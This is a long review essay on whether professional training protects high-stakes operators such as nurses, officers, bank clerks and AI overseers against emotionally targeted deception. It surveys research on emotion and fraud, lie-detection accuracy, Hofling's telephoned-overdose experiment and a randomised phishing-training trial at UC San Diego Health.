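# Does professional training protect high-stakes operators from emotionally targeted deception?

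## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Emotionally targeted deception is designed to exploit a feeling in its target, such as fear, affection, loyalty, greed or the wish to help. In 2022 David Slater, a retired army lieutenant colonel with a top secret clearance at US Strategic Command, sent secret information about the war in Ukraine to someone on a dating site who claimed to be a woman living there. When he pleaded guilty in 2025, US attorney Lesley Woods said that his years of military experience "should have caused him to be suspicious" (Department of Justice, *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Disclose Unlawfully Classified National Defense Information*).

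Woods assumed, as many people do, that long professional training makes a person harder to fool. The question is whether that is true of nurses, soldiers, reactor operators, bankers and the staff who supervise AI systems, and, where it is, how the training helps and for how long.

### The people and the lures

A high-stakes operator is a person who can cause serious harm with a single decision at work. Examples include a reactor operator, a nurse with the keys to the drug cupboard, an officer with access to secrets, and an AI overseer who can approve or stop what a system does. A shop assistant who falls for a false story costs the shop a little money, so the owner can judge the staff by their average over a year. An average is not very useful for judging high-stakes operators, because their first mistake may be the one that causes serious harm.

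A lure is the story that a deceptive message tells to get its target to act. Not every lure is emotional. A clerk may pay a forged invoice because it shows the usual supplier and the usual amount. A forger who poses as the chief executive, stuck at an airport and begging for a transfer within the hour, is counting on the clerk's loyalty and some fear of letting the boss down. Real lures tend to mix emotional and unemotional appeals. Researchers who sorted the language of mass-marketed scams, in work that the Stanford Center on Longevity summarises, found that appeals to trust and authority typically went together with vividly emotional triggers. This mixture makes the role of emotion hard to study, because a clerk who obeys the false chief executive may have acted out of feeling or just out of a habit of obeying the boss.

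### Three things that people call training

An employer who says that its staff are trained may mean any of three things, and they teach different skills.

Role training is the training that qualifies someone for a job. The U.S. federal rules for reactor operators (eCFR) describe a "systems approach to training," in which the trainer systematically analyzes the job, derives learning objectives from that analysis, and designs the course around them. The requalification rules (FindLaw) require operators to handle the controls and to study subjects that include plant instrumentation, protection systems, radiation control, and normal, abnormal and emergency procedures. None of these subjects concerns people who lie to the crew, and a trainer following this approach will cover such deception only if the analysis lists dealing with it as part of the job.

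Awareness training means teaching staff to recognise scams and attacks, usually through short courses or simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its own staff harmless imitations of fraudulent emails and records who falls for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines it more broadly, as a foundational cybersecurity or privacy programme for all personnel that also covers acceptable uses of an organisation's systems. Merritt, Hansche and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program*, report that US federal organisations use "awareness" and "training" inconsistently, and they group everything under the term "learning program". They use "role-based training" to mean extra cybersecurity instruction for people with security duties, whereas role training in the sense above means training in the job itself, such as nursing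 for a nurse.

Resistance training teaches military personnel to withstand capture, interrogation and propaganda. The American version is part of SERE (survival, evasion, resistance and escape). Whiteman Air Force Base's *SERE* (2018) describes long days of simulated interrogation, nights without sleep and constant physical activity. The training is based on the Code of Conduct for members of the armed forces, which dates from a 1955 executive order. The Department of Defense's *Code of Conduct (CoC) Training and Education* (2001) assigned responsibility for teaching that code. Trainees in a mock interrogation know that the interrogator is playing the enemy. An officer exchanging messages with an apparent girlfriend doesn't know that an enemy is involved, so practice in resisting interrogation may not prepare anyone for this kind of deception.

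### Recognition, composure, procedure

Training could protect an operator in three ways. One is recognition, which means spotting the deception. For example, an accounts clerk sees that one letter is wrong in the supplier's email address, and stops.

Composure means keeping one's judgement while feeling strong emotion. Suppose a sobbing man rings a hospital ward and begs the nurse to tell him which room his wife is in. A composed nurse pities him and may well believe him, but can still think about who else might ring with the same story.

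Procedure means making a required check regardless of what one believes. For example, a bank officer might call back every customer, honest or not, on the number in the bank's own records before changing any payment details. This call is an independent check, which means confirming a request through a person or channel that the requester does not control.

A procedure can work even after the deception has succeeded. A bank officer who believes every word of a fraudulent message can still make the required call and discover the fraud. But following the procedure depends on composure. A frightened officer may skip the call just this once, or dial the number in the message and reach the deceiver. If the bank's software blocks payments that lack a second signature, any protection this provides comes from the software and doesn't count as a success for training.

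Researchers can sometimes tell whether training worked through recognition, procedure or composure. Staff who report a message as suspicious have recognised it, and staff who say they believed it but checked anyway were following procedure. Composure is harder to observe. A good test would try two lures that make the same request, one emotional and one flat, on both trained and untrained people. If training narrows the gap between how often people fall for each lure, it has probably steadied them. If it reduces both rates equally, recognition or procedure is the more likely explanation.

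### What calm people do not foresee

Psychologists have reason to doubt that people can stay composed, and *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) gives the main account of why. Loewenstein's "visceral factors" include hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, craving, moods and emotions. Each feels good or bad in itself (mostly bad), and each changes how much a person wants other things. Fear, for example, makes escape more attractive. Loewenstein holds that a strong enough visceral factor crowds out virtually every goal except relieving it. Attention narrows to whatever would bring relief, to the present moment and to oneself. He also holds that people who are not in such a state underestimate how much it will affect them.

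The crowding out depends on how intense the emotion is. Mild fear often leads people to take sensible precautions, while extreme fear makes them panic or freeze. So a faintly worrying message might make an operator more careful. Loewenstein observes that con men are expert at rapidly arousing greed and pity, and that they insist on immediate action, presumably because they know that such feelings subside.

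The underestimation can be put formally. Let v(x, a, 0) be the value that a person's behaviour shows him placing on an action x, available now, when a feeling stands at level a. Let v̂ be the value that he predicted beforehand. Take a strong feeling a\* and a weaker one a, both above the neutral level, and two actions x\* and x that he expected to find equally attractive in those two states. Then:

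if a\* > a and v̂(x\*, a\*, 0) = v̂(x, a, 0), then v(x\*, a\*, 0) > v(x, a, 0).

A calm person forecasts that the pull will be the same under a weaker and a stronger feeling, but when the moment comes, it is greater under the stronger one. An operator who says in a quiet classroom that she would never break a rule for a caller in tears is making this kind of forecast.

Much of the evidence comes from far outside the workplace. In a 1984 study that Loewenstein recounts, Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during the birth. A majority preferred to avoid it, but most of them changed their minds once labour began. Women who had given birth before did so too, which casts doubt on the idea that experiencing something teaches a person to foresee it. In another study, subjects learned how many people in Stanley Milgram's experiments had obeyed an order to give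 what they believed were powerful electric shocks, and most subjects still thought that they would have refused. Memory may be part of the explanation. When Morley asked people in 1993 to recall a past pain, 59% could recall something of the sensation, 41% could recall none of it, and nobody felt the pain again.

Labour pain is much stronger than the alarm an email can cause, and Loewenstein called his claims "propositions" to mark them as tentative. The practical lesson still seems safe. *The dissolution of temporal distance increases risk-taking* (2018) concludes that anyone who wants to know how people behave under a particular mixture of emotions should test the behaviour directly. A survey in which staff say they would refuse a suspicious request is therefore poor evidence that they would. The design of resistance training fits this advice fairly well, because it makes people act while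 exhausted and under pressure instead of asking them to imagine it.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

The case for recognition is stronger at the outset, because experts clearly recognise things that other people miss. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when that happens. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, and Klein had studied the successes of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a memory that provides the answer.

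Skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and a chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers do not meet the first condition, because a share's price already reflects whatever public information might have predicted it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise "emerges only under specifiable conditions".

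Professionals can also be skilled at one part of their job and weaker at another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". One of their examples is an auditor who may be excellent at checking what customers owe a company but much weaker at detecting signs of fraud. The example comes from a personal communication, so it is an illustration more than a finding. Still, a nurse who is very good at spotting infection could plausibly be no better than anyone else at spotting a visitor's lies.

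Unlike a fire, a deceiver can learn which cues an operator relies on and imitate them. Suppose 90% of genuine payment requests carry the right reference number, but only 10% of forged ones do. The number is then nine times as common among genuine requests, so a clerk does well to rely on it. Once forgers learn to copy it and 90% of forged requests carry it too, the number no longer helps the clerk tell them apart, but the clerk still trusts it.

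Feedback is also unreliable, because successful deception goes unnoticed. A clerk may hear nothing for weeks after paying a forged invoice, but gets an angry call the same afternoon after holding up a genuine one. After a year of this, the clerk has learned from experience that checking causes trouble. Kahneman and Klein use Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments in which people are likely to develop wrong intuitions. Hogarth's example was an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid and confirmed them by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

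People may be able to learn to catch liars under some conditions. Kahneman and Klein count poker, a game that involves bluffing, as a high-validity environment. A serious player sees thousands of hands under fixed rules and often sees the cards at the end. Simulated phishing is meant to give office staff similar practice, with repeated trials and immediate feedback, but the cues in a trainer's imitations may not match those in the attacker's next message. Role training may also help more directly. Real experts can notice when a situation is anomalous, so a lure that gets the technical details wrong ought to look odd to a specialist, though a deceiver who knows the trade will get them right.

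According to Kahneman and Klein, people cannot tell whether an intuition comes from skill by how it feels or how confident they are in it. They add that professionals skilled at one task are prone to overconfidence in a neighbouring one. Experiments on resistance to persuasion, which the Stanford Center on Longevity also summarises, found that many people do not believe they are vulnerable and so do not absorb warnings. Role training could therefore make some operators more vulnerable than before, if the confidence they earn in their work carries over to judging strangers. This is a conjecture, but an experiment could test it.

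### Transfer

Transfer is the use of something learned in one setting in a different one. Anyone who expects role training to protect against deception is expecting transfer. For example, they expect training for a hospital ward or control room to help someone handle a deceptive phone call, or resistance training to help an officer handle deception on a dating site.

*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that shows how little of what people learn can carry over to a similar situation. Some participants owned a coffee mug or a similar trinket and stated the lowest price they would take for it. Others acted as buyers' agents and made offers. The agents began by offering too little, because people become attached to what they own and ask more for it than others expect. Over four rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner, the agents' offers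 rose. The experimenters then opened a new market with the same procedure but a different object of similar retail value. The agents' first offers fell back to well below the owners' prices, as though they had learned nothing about owners in general.

The agents in that experiment had money at stake and received prompt, clear and accurate feedback, so they had better conditions for learning than most workplaces offer. Van Boven and colleagues connect the result with other research in which people changed their behaviour and got the outcome they wanted without understanding the psychology behind it, so a superficial change of situation wiped out the learning. Bargaining over mugs is not deception, and the size of the effect may well differ, but the worry still applies to training against deception. An employee who has learned to distrust emails about missed parcels may have learned only about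 parcels, when the employer wanted to teach distrust of any message that makes the recipient anxious and hurried, including a telephone call or a plea from a friend.

### What would count as protection

The claim that training "protects" operators must be one that a test could show to be false. The basic measure is the failure rate, the share of people who take the unsafe action when tested once. A low rate on its own proves little, because a clumsy lure fools hardly anyone. A fall from 10% before a course to 5% after it also proves little if the second lure was easier to spot or the staff had read about a fraud in the newspaper that week. Showing that training protects people requires a control group, comparable people who face the same test without the training. The comparison is most convincing when people are assigned to the groups at random.

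The effect must also last. Durability is how long a training effect persists without a refresher, so a test on the day of the course cannot measure it. Loewenstein cites a 1953 experiment in which people heard mildly, moderately or strongly frightening lectures on dental hygiene. Immediately afterwards, more fear went with more vigilance, but a week later the relationship had reversed. Finally, the effect must transfer to new lures, because deceivers may use lures the course didn't cover.

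Even a training effect that passes all these tests may be too small for a high-stakes job, because deceivers can try again. If an operator fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of resisting one attempt is 1 − p, and the chance of resisting n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraudster tries one lure on each of twenty bank clerks who can release large payments, and untrained clerks fail 10% of the time, the chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Training that halves the failure rate to 5% would be an excellent result by the usual standards, but the bank's risk would still be about 64%. Reducing that risk to 5% would require a failure rate of about 0.26%, or one clerk in 390. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they may not be. A clerk who spots the lure can warn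 the others, which lowers the risk, and a fraudster who learns from each refusal can raise it.

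## Experiments on emotion, lie detection and false orders

Psychologists have mostly studied emotion and training separately, rather than testing emotional and unemotional lures on trained and untrained people in one experiment. Some have excited or angered people and then shown them dishonest advertisements. Others have asked police officers and students to pick out liars, or have posed as doctors and telephoned nurses with dangerous orders. The advertising experiments are mainly evidence about composure, and the lie-detection experiments are mainly evidence about recognizing deception. The nurses had a procedure to follow, but most of those in the first experiment ignored it.

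### Excitement, anger and misleading advertisements

If strong feeling crowds out other goals, as Loewenstein argues, excited or angry people should be easier to defraud than calm ones. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, tested this on 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 people aged 30 to 40. They recruited participants through a survey firm and community advertisements, and did not report their occupations. The experiment is therefore evidence about how emotion affects people in general, but not about whether a nurse or a banker would have done better.

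Participants played a rigged computer game for money, in which they had to press a key while a star was on the screen. They were randomly assigned to one of three versions. In the exciting version, players lost a fairly large sum (such as $5) early in each round and then won money in small steps, to the sound of clapping or a cash register. In the infuriating version, they won a fairly large sum early and then lost money in small steps, to the sound of booing or a buzzer. In the third version, they won and lost only small sums, and there were no sounds. After each of eight rounds, participants looked for 30 seconds at an advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had designated as misleading, such as one that exaggerated how much fuel a car product would save. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they believed a claim in the advertisement and how likely they would be to buy the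 product if cost didn't matter.

Excited and angry participants both rated themselves about half a point more likely to buy than calm participants did, but they did not believe the advertisements significantly more. If real frauds work the same way, a course that teaches people to spot false claims may be addressing the wrong problem, because a person can doubt a story and still act on it. The nurse with the sobbing caller, for example, might half suspect him and still give him the room number.

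The half-point result comes only from the 139 participants who reacted to the game as intended. In the two emotional versions, between 52% and 59% of each age group did so. The effect weakened when Kircanski and colleagues included everyone in the analysis, which they took as a sign that the emotion was responsible. But the result could also come from excluding people according to how they reacted, which can undo the comparability that random assignment creates. Perhaps people who get excited by a rigged game are also more likely to be attracted to a gadget for the car. The researchers found no significant differences between those who reacted and those who didn't in age, education or anything else they had measured at the outset, which is reassuring but can't rule out differences they didn't measure.

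Age mattered less than the researchers had expected. Excitement raised the purchase rating by an estimated 0.55 points among older adults and anger by 0.63, compared with 0.43 and 0.35 among younger adults. Chance could easily have produced the gap between the age groups. The Stanford Center on Longevity's summary of the experiment describes the younger group's increase as similar but smaller, and not statistically significant on its own. People who scored five points higher on a vocabulary test gave purchase ratings about half a point lower, a difference about as large as the effect of emotion, although this is only a correlation.

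The emotions in this experiment were carried over from a game and were unrelated to the products, whereas fraudsters build emotion around the offer itself. Kircanski and colleagues cite a study by DeLiema, Yon and Wilber, who found that people selling bogus annuities had learned to put customers into an "emotional ether". Emotion tied to the offer might well have a larger effect than emotion from a game. But nobody in the experiment spent any money, and people may be more willing to give a product a high rating than to spend their savings on it.

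Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment exactly. The nearest later test is *Examining the influence of emotional arousal and scam preventive messaging* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers put people in a positive, negative or neutral state, checked the result with heart-rate trackers and questionnaires, and asked whether they would buy things in a simulated online shopping scam. Emotional arousal made no difference, but people who saw a scam-prevention poster that treated emotional reactions as normal were less susceptible than people who saw one that appealed to reasoning. This is weak evidence for training people to expect their own feelings, because the researchers compared the two posters with each other, and it is hard to say whether the first helped or the second did harm.

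In 2011 Berger reported that, in an experiment with 40 undergraduates, those who were physically aroused were more likely to email a news article to other people. Two later replications, with 111 and 160 participants, measured sharing on social media instead and found no such effect.

The laboratory evidence on emotion is therefore weaker than the theory behind it. The experiments induced only mild feelings, as ethics committees would require, and Loewenstein's claim is about intense ones. Still, showing that professional training keeps people composed when faced with fraud requires a reliable effect of emotion for the training to reduce, and these experiments haven't quite demonstrated one.

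### Professionals as lie-catchers

Researchers have studied recognition far more thoroughly. In the usual experiment, people watch or listen to strangers, about half of whom are lying, and say which ones they believe. Guessing would give 50% correct. The standard meta-analysis, by Bond and DePaulo in 2006, pooled the results of 206 studies with 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time on average. The judges tended to believe the speakers, so they correctly identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

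Bond and DePaulo also compared experts, such as police officers, with everyone else and found a difference of d = −0.03. Here d is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so the two groups were practically identical, with experts scoring very slightly lower. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen expert would beat a randomly chosen non-expert about 49% of the time.

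Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, found much the same across 108 studies and 16,537 people. Professionals such as police officers, judges and psychologists averaged 55.5% accuracy, and students and other citizens averaged 54.2%. In these tests, accuracy was not significantly related to experience, education or confidence.

Professionals may not be any better at detecting lies told by people they deal with every day. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarises a 2017 meta-analysis which found that adults were generally no better than chance at detecting children's lies, whether or not they were professionals.

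Poor feedback helps explain why experience adds so little, since police officers hear many lies but seldom find out for certain which statements were lies. A more basic problem may be that the cues are too faint for anyone to learn.

These figures are for professionals whose work involves judging whether people are truthful. Reactor operators and nurses receive much less preparation for that task. Their role training is unlikely to make them better at it than detectives, and no result in these meta-analyses suggests that it does.

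### What lie-detection training adds

Training aimed directly at lie detection does better than experience. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. The overall effect was g = 0.33, where g is d corrected for small samples. Assuming bell curves again, the average trained person outscored about 63% of untrained people, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

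The number of extra correct answers a g of 0.33 represents depends on how widely people's scores vary. If untrained people average 54% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, it would raise the average to a little over 57%. That is a real improvement, but an operator who is wrong about 43% of the time shouldn't release payments based on a feeling about the caller.

In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, training improved accuracy on lies (g = 0.42) but hardly changed it on truths (g = 0.06). This is better than the result of a course that just made people suspicious, which would have improved accuracy on lies and reduced it on truths. But accuracy on truths matters a great deal at work, where most people are honest. Imagine that a bank receives 1,000 calls, ten from fraudsters, and that its clerk judges them as accurately as Bond and DePaulo's average judge.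 The clerk would suspect about five of the fraudsters and 386 honest customers. If training helped the clerk catch a sixth fraudster, all 386 honest customers would still be under suspicion. A real clerk would soon become less suspicious, since nearly every accusation would be wrong, and would then miss more of the fraudsters.

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* reports larger effects for training on verbal content, such as how much detail an account contains. Training on facial expressions, gestures or tone of voice had smaller effects, as did telling people whether each of their judgements was right. The weak result for feedback is a little surprising, given how much weight Kahneman and Klein put on it. But they also say the environment must offer valid cues, and feedback can't help people learn where there are none.

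One popular course teaches people to notice micro-expressions, very brief facial movements that supposedly reveal a hidden emotion. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to this training, a bogus course or no course. Each person judged whether the people in five videos were lying or telling the truth. The trained group did no better than the others. With about 30 people in each group and five videos per person, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

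Defenders of such training blame the quality of the early courses. Matsumoto (2012) notes that most of the courses in Frank and Feeley's meta-analysis of 11 training studies lasted less than an hour or taught behaviours with no proven link to lying. Frank and Feeley still found a modest benefit. According to Matsumoto, a later review of nine more studies, many of which used more precise techniques, found much larger gains. However, only three of the 16 trained groups in that review were law enforcement officers, and Matsumoto's article appears on the website of Humintell, a company that sells this kind of training. Hauch and colleagues drew on more studies than either review, so their modest average is the safer guide.

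### Do high stakes make liars easier to catch?

A student who lies in a laboratory about what he thinks of a film has nothing to lose, but a murderer or a spy has a lot at stake and may be frightened enough for it to show. If so, the 54% figure could underestimate how well people detect serious lies, especially professionals, who are used to them. Frank and Feeley included high stakes among six challenges for research on lie-detection training. They wanted studies to use high-stakes lies that are relevant to the trainees' work, to train and test people properly, and to find out whether the skill carries over to other situations (transfer) and lasts (durability). Researchers have rarely tested transfer or durability.

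The main reply is that the signs of lying are weak. DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible cues in a 2003 meta-analysis and found that most had no link with deception and the rest generally had only a faint one. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond asked whether people go wrong by relying on bad cues or because good ones hardly exist. They compared how strongly each cue correlates with being judged a liar and with actually lying. People tend to suspect those who seem incompetent, for example (a correlation of 0.59, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one). On the whole, the cues people relied on matched the ones that do accompany lying. People therefore erred mainly because the cues are weak, which leaves few mistaken beliefs about liars for a course to correct.

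Many of the lies behind those cue studies were also low-stakes laboratory lies, so the studies don't fully answer the objection. Lies told in earnest would be better evidence. In *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, young and older adults judged real emotional pleas, some of them made by murderers who were lying. Both age groups donated about $31 to the deceptive murderers, even though these liars had a great deal at stake. Older adults were more inclined to believe the pleas, and those who were more inclined to believe them gave more. The participants weren't professionals, however, so a defender of police intuition could still ask for a test on detectives.

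For most high-stakes operators, this dispute may not matter much. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* points out that most scams arrive by telephone or over the internet, so the target has no face to read. Unlike laboratory judges, the target also has to decide whether to act. Verbal content is the one kind of cue available in an email, and it is the kind for which training worked best. But a fraudster can polish an email before sending it, whereas a suspect in an interview has to improvise, so skill in judging improvised accounts may not transfer to polished ones.

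### Nurses and a false doctor

In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment on nurses who did not know they were being tested. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the procedure. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten and give a patient 20 mg, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The drug was a harmless sugar pill, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient received it.

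A caller ordered nurses by telephone to give a drug at twice the maximum dose on the box. The drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules forbade nurses to give medicine on a telephoned instruction. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the drug. Only one questioned who the caller was and why he was on the ward.

Dr Smith's story relied mostly on authority and haste, so it is at best a mild case of emotionally targeted deception. But the nurses told interviewers afterwards that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. A nurse who obeyed may have feared an argument, or may just have been doing what she did most nights. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because every nurse heard the same story.

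The nurses who took the calls don't seem to have obeyed for lack of knowledge. Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 other people, 21 student nurses and 12 graduate nurses, and asked what they would do. All the students and ten of the graduates said they would refuse. The comparison is imperfect because these were different people and most were still in training, but their training had evidently taught them the right answer. Hearing about other people's obedience doesn't seem to make people more realistic about their own, either. Simply Psychology cites a 2025 study of 414 adults by Mazzocco and colleagues, in which learning Milgram's results made no significant difference to what people predicted for themselves.

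Recognition and procedure both failed in this experiment. About half of the 21 who complied hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The rest noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Doctors and nurses broke the rule against telephoned orders so routinely that no one paused over it anymore.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 hospital nurses with another order for an overdose. Only two prepared to give it.

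| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the caller gave | An unknown Dr Smith | A real physician known to the nurses |
| Drug | Astroten, invented for the experiment | Valium, a familiar sedative |
| Colleagues to consult | None at hand | Freely available |
| Nurses who began to comply | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Small samples can't explain a difference this large. With 22 nurses, the true rate in Hofling's conditions could plausibly lie anywhere from 77% to nearly 100%. With 18, the rate in Rank and Jacobson's could lie between about 1% and 35%. But at least three things changed between the studies, and eleven years had passed, so nobody can say for certain which change caused the difference.

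The familiar name is the least likely explanation. If anything, a nurse should find it harder to refuse a doctor she knows, although she might also feel freer to argue with one. The familiar drug is a more likely explanation, because a nurse knows what too much Valium does to a patient and could not know what too much Astroten would do. Her role training covers how to recognize a dangerous dose, so she can refuse the order without working out that the caller is an impostor, which the lie-detection studies suggest she would do badly. The same knowledge would also protect the patient from an honest doctor's mistake.

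If this is right, role training should protect operators best when the deceiver asks for something visibly wrong by the standards of the job. It should do little when an impostor makes an ordinary request, such as asking for a patient's room number or a change to a supplier's bank details.

The other strong candidate explanation is the chance to consult colleagues, which JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, credits with reducing compliance in Rank and Jacobson's study. Asking a colleague about an odd order is a kind of independent procedural check, even if no rule requires it. An experiment could settle the matter by varying the drug and the presence of colleagues separately. If nurses working alone refused the Valium but gave the Astroten, the explanation would be knowledge of the drug, and if nurses with colleagues refused both, it would be consultation.

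A failure rate of 11% is still worrying. If an impostor telephoned ten nurses under Rank and Jacobson's conditions, and each nurse acted independently, there would be about a 69% chance that at least one would prepare the overdose.

For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking about the last time in their own practice that they had carried out or refused an order they felt could harm a patient. According to JoVE, a sense of personal responsibility distinguished the nurses who refused. Dr Smith's promise to sign the form later may have worked partly by relieving the nurse of that responsibility. The survey relied on memory and could only capture orders that the nurse thought could be harmful at the time, so about half of the nurses who obeyed Dr Smith would have had nothing to report.

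More recent experiments use simulated emergencies, in which participants know the patient isn't real. Simply Psychology describes one from 2022 by Violato and colleagues, who had 59 students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine work with an actor playing a senior anaesthetist. The actor kept failing to get a breathing tube into a mannequin, and 38 of the students challenged him directly. The researchers had expected that giving students more to think about would make them less likely to speak up, but it was associated with more challenges. So mental strain doesn't always make people more compliant, though having a lot to think about is different from being afraid.

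In 2020 Delaloye and colleagues tested 48 teams on a simulated resuscitation of a child. An actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong drug for the heart rhythm, and half of the teams followed the order. These were professionals working alongside colleagues, so the presence of colleagues is evidently not enough to prevent such errors. Teams tended to follow the order when their members challenged one another poorly and when the actor was more domineering. In Rank and Jacobson's study, the order came by telephone, so the nurse could hang up and ask someone who had not heard the caller. In the resuscitation room, a doubtful nurse would have had to ask colleagues while the actor stood among them.

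## Randomised trials of phishing training at work

The nurses in the studies by Hofling's team and by Rank and Jacobson each faced one deceptive phone call, and they had not been trained to deal with it. Large employers now send fake phishing messages to their own staff several times a year and train the people who fall for them. When an employer randomly withholds the training from some staff, this routine becomes an experiment on thousands of people doing their ordinary jobs.

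### How embedded training works

A simulated phishing email might say that a colleague has shared a document, and software records who clicks on the link. In embedded training, clicking also opens a web page that explains that the email was a test and how to spot the next one. The theory is that people learn best straight after a mistake. Staff who don't click never see the page, so if 10% of staff click, at most 10% learn from it.

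Failure rates can fall for reasons other than training or an easier lure. Some people who clicked on the first email were probably tired or hurried that day and would have done better next time without a lesson. Others may have stopped reading their email. Bender, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing feedback*, describe a 2013 test by Jansson and von Solms on 25,579 users of an academic email system. Fewer users responded to the second false email than to the first, but fewer were using the system by then. Changes like these should affect a control group as much as the people who get the lesson.

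### The UC San Diego Health trial

The fullest test of this kind took place at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre that employs doctors and nurses as well as office workers in finance, personnel and IT. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 full-time employees there in 2023. The medical centre sent each employee one of ten different emails each month, in one of four sequences. Clicking the link counted as a failure.

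The medical centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of nearly 4,000. Members of the control group who clicked saw an error page that didn't mention phishing. Each of the other four groups had its own version of a training page. The page offered either tips to read ("static") or questions to answer ("interactive"), and its example was either generic or the email the employee had just fallen for ("contextual").

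The trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training cut the odds of failing by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14%. The benefit is probably real, but it is much smaller than the differences between lures. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy.

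| Subject of the email | Failure rate, control group | Failure rates, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Login to an account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

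Training had its largest proportional effect with the email about logging in to an account, where the trained groups failed about a third as often as the control group. It had almost no effect with the vacation email, where one trained group did slightly worse than the control group. An attacker's switch from a dull email to a persuasive one raises the failure rate far more than training lowers it.

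Every employee also had to take an annual online course in security awareness, much of it about phishing. Studies suggest that the effects of such lessons fade within months, so if the course worked, people who had just taken it should have done better than people who were overdue for it. There was no significant difference between them. A permanent benefit could also explain this result, since the medical centre had no comparison group that skipped the course, but it would be surprising if one set of videos and quizzes a year had a permanent effect.

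### Why the lesson had so little effect

Most employees did not read the training page. Depending on the version, they closed it immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, although software that blocks web scripts may account for some of these. More than three-quarters of sessions lasted less than a minute. Employees reached the end and pressed the confirmation button in only 24% of sessions. Boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to be the reason, because they finished 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones.

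Among people whose clicks had taken them to an interactive training page, those who had finished one had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who hadn't. This would be a useful gain if the page caused it, but people chose whether to finish, so the random assignment doesn't show that it did. Those who finished were probably more careful with email already.

Ho and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. If careful people were more likely to finish, those who finished a static page should also have done better later, and they did not. This argument is reasonable, but the two kinds of page may select different people. An employee can finish a static page by scrolling down and pressing the button, whereas the interactive page requires an answer to every question. Employees finished 33% of sessions with the generic static page and only 16% with the generic interactive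 one, so those who finished the interactive page may well be more conscientious. A trial could settle this by requiring a random half of the people who click to finish the interactive page.

Each additional static page a person finished was associated with about 18% higher odds of failing again. This suggests that the pages did harm, but self-selection could also explain it, because only people who keep failing get the chance to finish several.

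### Eight attempts on the same people

The formula for repeated attempts shows how little 1.7 points is worth against a persistent attacker. Suppose that untrained staff fail 14% of the time and trained staff 12.3%, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that a person fails at least once in eight attempts is then:

untrained: 1 − 0.86^8 ≈ 70%

trained: 1 − 0.877^8 ≈ 65%

In the actual trial, 56% of employees failed at least once. The true failure rates were a little lower than the illustrative ones, but that explains only part of the gap. If every employee had been equally likely to fall for each lure, about 65% would have failed at least once at the trial's failure rates, and about 1% at least four times. Because fewer employees than that failed at all, and more (3.5%) failed at least four times, some people must be more prone to failing than others.

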